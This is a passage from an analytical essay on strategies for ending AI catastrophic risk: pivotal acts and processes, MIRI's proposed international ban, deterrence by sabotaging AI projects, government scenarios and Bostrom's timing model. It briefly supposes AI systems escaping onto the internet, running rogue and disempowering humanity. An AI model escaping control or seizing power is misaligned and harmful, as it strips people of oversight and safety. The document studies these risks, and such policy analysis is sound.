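Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to use them. A company might claim something like a right of self-defence, since a rival's AI could kill its staff along with everyone else. But the company alone would be judging the danger, the safety of its own AI and the lack of alternatives, and it would stand to gain a great deal of power by deciding to act. Public authorities can make the same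 mistakes, but courts, legislatures or other states have some chance of correcting them.

In June 2022, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed an alternative to pivotal acts, in which many institutions together achieve the same outcome. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the internet far more secure and use a network of devices to shut down, with electromagnetic pulses, equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed the whole system, but a pivotal process if states and companies each built a part, such as one company designing the devices and various states installing them. Critch argues that such a process is safer and more practical than one laboratory trying to do it all, though he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

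### The replies

In the comments on Critch's proposal, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a fair criticism of the example. Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, though it does change who has to agree to it.

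A longer reply in the same discussion distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A project that avoids drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may still happen. For example, in early 2020 American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests, which prevented harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. The commenter welcomed pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because people might need one and then have to plan it in a hurry. Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%, and complained that the definition excludes the combined effect of many small improvements.

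John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* that Critch had left out the main comparison, because listing the problems with acting alone proves little unless acting together is easier. Critch replied that Wentworth was neglecting the harm done by intending to act alone. Wentworth answered that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for rivals' reactions.

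Wentworth's claim that acting alone is at least a hundred times more likely to succeed is very strong, because it implies that acting together has at most a 1% chance. His side's main evidence was that governments handle easier problems badly. They had not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly, so a ban on dangerous AI looked hopeless. Some people suggested trying to ban gain-of-function research first, as practice.

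Another participant asked what a team would do on the day after it melted the world's GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat their armies, and would then have to govern or control the governments. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented new ones from being made. He suggested AI-written propaganda or long-lasting nanomachines as ways to avoid a war, but did not claim they were realistic. This is a serious problem for the third class in general, because its main attraction is that the AI needs to do only a few limited tasks, and keeping the world safe for decades may require more than that.

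### Christiano: no single act has to be decisive

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejects the idea that a single act must end the risk period. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that a policy of not building it would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed. But he expects AI to become useful for research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Aligned systems could then speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI might exploit to grow.

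These contributions would lower the risk from each later project, and if they lowered it fast enough, the total risk would stay limited without anyone seizing control. Yudkowsky's reply to such plans is that a single project that ignores the new safety methods can still destroy the world. Christiano's plan has time to work if takeoff is slow enough that AI spends years being useful but not yet overwhelming. If that stage lasts a few days, one project's decision could determine the outcome.

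Christiano also doubts that a company could get away with a pivotal act. A company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how forcefully governments would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret. Christiano considers ordinary policy influence a long shot too, but gives it better odds of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

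### MIRI turns to a ban

MIRI has since moved from Dewey's third class to his first. In December 2020, Soares reported that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had made limited progress and that senior staff had become more pessimistic about it. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) sets out the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better and can keep it secure. MIRI continued some technical research but doubted that it would produce results in time.

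MIRI could change strategy without finding treaties easy, because a pivotal act works only if somebody first aligns the AI that performs it. If there is a 2% chance of doing that in time, the plan has at most a 2% chance of success, however easy the act itself would be. Wentworth's comparison then no longer favours acting alone by a large factor, and a treaty with a 5% chance of success would be the better bet. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning matches MIRI's stated pessimism about alignment research.

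In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction, whatever their intentions. They want an international ban, with the most powerful AI chips gathered where inspectors can monitor them, and an end to published research on more efficient AI methods. These measures address the condition in *AGI Ruin* that a halt must stop progress in both hardware and software.

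In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that turns the idea into rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track chips to check that members comply, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The researchers thought that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but that later advances could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

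The ban is meant to create time, as the end of the acute risk period was in the older plan. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using that time to make people more intelligent, which is one of the pivotal acts on Yudkowsky's earlier list. They also accept that states may have to destroy a data centre whose owners refuse to stop. Members of a treaty have a better claim to use force than a company could have, because they have consented to the rules and must obey them too. A country that never signed has not consented, so the members would have to justify force against it with much the same argument from self-defence.

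## Whether the list is complete, and what each ending would cost

Using force against a country that never agreed to stop is a serious drawback, so it matters whether Dewey's four classes of strategy are the only ways to end the risk period.

### The list as a series of choices

Dewey presents the classes as a list. The following reconstruction, which is not his, gets the same list from three questions.

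1. Do dangerous projects stop, or does every project become safe? All four classes take the first option.
2. If they stop, do their owners agree to it, or does somebody have the power to make them? An agreement is international coordination.
3. If somebody has that power, who is it? It could be an AI acting on its own judgement (sovereign AI), people using powerful AI (an AI-empowered project), or people using anything else (other decisive technological advantage).

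For the third question, the list is complete by definition, because "anything else" covers every technology that the first two answers leave out. But that doesn't help anyone find such a technology.

The main omission, at the first question, is that a safe way of building AI might spread to every project without anyone enforcing it. Dewey's third condition, that many projects may be unable or unwilling to devote the necessary resources to safety, makes this doubtful. But it could still happen if the safe method required almost no extra resources, or made AI so much more useful that even reckless developers adopted it to win customers. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, describes something similar in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He thinks the big win in alignment research would be a technique that requires few extra resources and keeps working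 far beyond human ability, but that it is unlikely to arrive soon.

The list also omits defence. A project's risk is the chance that its AI is dangerous multiplied by the chance that a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe. Good enough defences would lower the second chance without stopping any project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defences can work alone, because they would have to hold against every kind of weapon. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to remain much easier to make than to defend against.

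The second question also leaves out the possibility that rivals of roughly equal strength could stop each other's projects by threats, with no agreement and nobody in charge.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe such a standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and they couldn't trust it not to. States therefore watch one another's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that come close to superintelligence. The threats start with covert sabotage and rise through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state then has little reason to start such a project, because it expects to lose it.

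Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is realistic. Data centres for advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

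The clearest trigger for an attack that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Rivals could use threats to demand inspections, but without inspections they wouldn't know when to make those threats.

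Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals, for example, have said that a bad enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how bad. This reply is reasonable for a moderate takeoff but much weaker for the fast takeoff in Dewey's title, which might be over before a foreign intelligence service could report it.

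MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer whose model is sabotaged can restore a saved copy. In two series of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. These were games with few players, so they are limited evidence about how real states would fare.

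If sabotage only causes delay, states have little incentive to hold back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying is expensive because the state must protect its project against attack, and that doing so while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions. This discourages racing, but a government that expects world domination or destruction may race anyway. MIRI thinks rivals would then have to threaten targets beyond AI, which makes war more likely.

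The standoff also depends on AI projects remaining easy to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that better protection could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving states with only missiles to threaten with. Barnett and Scher add that security must keep terrorists from stealing a model without keeping out a rival government.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, asks whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. As a prediction, it may be partly right even if the standoff is unstable, since states have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. As a way to end the risk period it is much less convincing, because the danger returns whenever the threats stop working. Suppose the regime has a 2% chance of failing catastrophically each year. It then has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, but only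 about a 36% chance of lasting fifty. (The 2% is an illustration.)

Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold only for "some years", until states can move to a verifiable system. MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can observe. Adding inspectors and agreed limits would make this international coordination, backed by a threat of force that a treaty would probably need anyway.

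### Four scenarios from 2025

Barnett and Scher, who work on technical governance at MIRI, instead describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI over the coming years and rate the danger of each.

| Scenario | Closest of Dewey's classes | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build the means to shut down dangerous AI work, then halt it worldwide | International coordination | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
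| The US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide | AI-empowered project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little government interference | None | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States hold AI back by threatening sabotage | None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They see human extinction as the likely default result of building superintelligence soon, and someone who thought alignment was easy would rate the second and third scenarios much safer.

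The national project fits Dewey's third class as long as officials make the decisions. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail, some of which could occur even after engineers had built an aligned superintelligence. The AI might be unable to stop a rival from launching nuclear weapons, or officials might refuse to use the AI for fear of abuses of power. Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability might be much safer than building superintelligence and then choosing a use for it.

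The light-touch scenario doesn't belong in any of Dewey's classes, because nobody stops anyone else from developing AI. Barnett and Scher can imagine it ending with a company or state gaining a decisive advantage, governments reaching an agreement with inspections, or defensive technology making other people's AI harmless. Dewey's classes cover the first two endings but not the third.

Even the global halt is only a partial match. Barnett and Scher say it might have to last decades or centuries, until people were confident that AI development could resume without catastrophe. A single international project, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, might then build advanced AI slowly. Like deterrence, the halt only limits the risk while it is in force, but states would be working together to end the risk.

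None of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios starts with a sovereign AI or a decisive lead in some other technology. The two schemes differ partly because Barnett and Scher describe what governments might do next, while Dewey's classes describe how the danger could end. Barnett and Scher also suggest that a national project could find its strategy too dangerous and switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt.

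### Many partial measures

Karnofsky doubts that the world needs to choose an ending now. He contrasts a plan, which people need when they would fail without one, with a "playbook" of measures that each improve the odds. The four kinds of measure are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and security against the theft of AI models. Partial success at any of them helps a little, even if the others go badly.

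In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, careful developers cooperate until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. Early AI systems with roughly human ability help with safety research and monitoring, so a small lead for the careful developers grows. Karnofsky thinks this could go well without any identifiable pivotal act, but it might still involve coercion. If standards succeeded on a large scale, he imagines the US and perhaps other governments imposing them abroad with sanctions, cyberwarfare or something more drastic.

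Suppose each project starts with a 10% risk, and four measures each cut the remaining risk by 30%. The risk per project falls to 2.4%. Humanity's chance of surviving 20 projects rises from 12% to about 62%, but its chance of surviving 100 projects is only about 9%. The playbook avoids the need for a decisive ending only if the measures keep improving fast enough, or if the careful developers eventually gain the power to stop everyone else, which would fall under one of Dewey's classes.

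The playbook also depends on how long takeoff lasts. Karnofsky expects a takeoff that is explosive by historical standards, perhaps with only months between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. He thinks a faster one is plausible, but has seen no reason to put its probability above 50%. Months might be enough for huge numbers of AI researchers to make progress on alignment, and a thief who took months to steal a model would get it late. Neither would help much if the whole takeoff lasted two days. He also assumes that aligned AIs could protect the world if they greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, which would be false if attack were much easier than defence.

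Karnofsky's list of four measures includes helping AI companies, which is controversial among people worried about AI because even a careful company adds to the race. He calls it the riskiest item on the list because he sees no reliable way to tell whether a company's leaders deserve trust. He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

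Three of Dewey's strategies end the risk period by giving one group or AI more power than everyone else. People who hold that power can at least change their minds, unlike a sovereign AI with fixed goals, but they will eventually have successors whom nobody outside the group chose. The same problem arises if their power comes from a technology other than AI.

Elections and courts might not be much protection. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson questions whether democratic government can keep working when events move at machine speed. Legislatures debate and courts hear appeals over months or years. In a fast takeoff, a project could go from a modest lead to control of the world before either reached a decision.

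International coordination spreads power among several governments, but it needs inspectors. Barnett and Scher warn that putting the world's computing power under central control creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. The inspectors' job also grows as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few huge data centres would then have to watch ordinary offices, and perhaps individual researchers. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI systems could do some of the watching and have their memories wiped afterwards, which would protect privacy if people could trust the systems' operators. They also note that algorithmic progress may slow as new ideas get harder to find.

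Treaties and a decisive advantage both require surveillance, since the holder of a decisive advantage also has to find out who is building AI, and for just as long. Members of a treaty can inspect each other and object to abuses, whereas a single dominant power inspects everyone without being accountable to anyone. Coordination therefore looks clearly better on this point, if governments can achieve it at all.

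### The cost of delay

A long halt would also postpone whatever good superintelligence could do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

In his simplest model, he compares average life expectancy if superintelligence is launched immediately with life expectancy if it is never launched. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

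Bostrom finds that if waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is often a few years at most, though it can be much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. In many such cases, Bostrom advises finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

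These models probably overstate the harm of a short pause. An average of 40 more years of life implies a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk. At a yearly death rate of 2.5%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 18%. At the actual rate, cutting it to about 19.4% is enough.

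The 97% figure also depends on a successful launch ending the risk period. If other projects continued at one a year, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, life expectancy after the launch would be about 93 years instead of 1,400. The acceptable risk would then fall from 97% to 57%. So Bostrom's calculation holds only if something like one of Dewey's strategies follows the first success.

The largest limitation, which Bostrom states openly, is that he counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and he acknowledges that on a view that counts those generations, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. In a preface to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left out that analysis to keep the paper from getting longer, and that an overall judgement would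 need to include other factors.

A halt might not mean losing all the medical benefits either. Barnett and Scher would still allow narrow AI in biology and medicine. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would make a longer wait more attractive, because fewer people would die during it. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach patients.

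Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to secret or military projects, or the system for enforcing the pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly once it was lifted. People might also lose patience with a pause that came too early, then refuse one when it would help. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they are better reasons for designing a pause carefully than for rejecting one.

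In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out what people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. That is a strong objection to a company or government launching superintelligence on everyone's behalf. A worldwide halt also raises the question of consent, since by Bostrom's reckoning old or seriously ill people have the most to lose from waiting.
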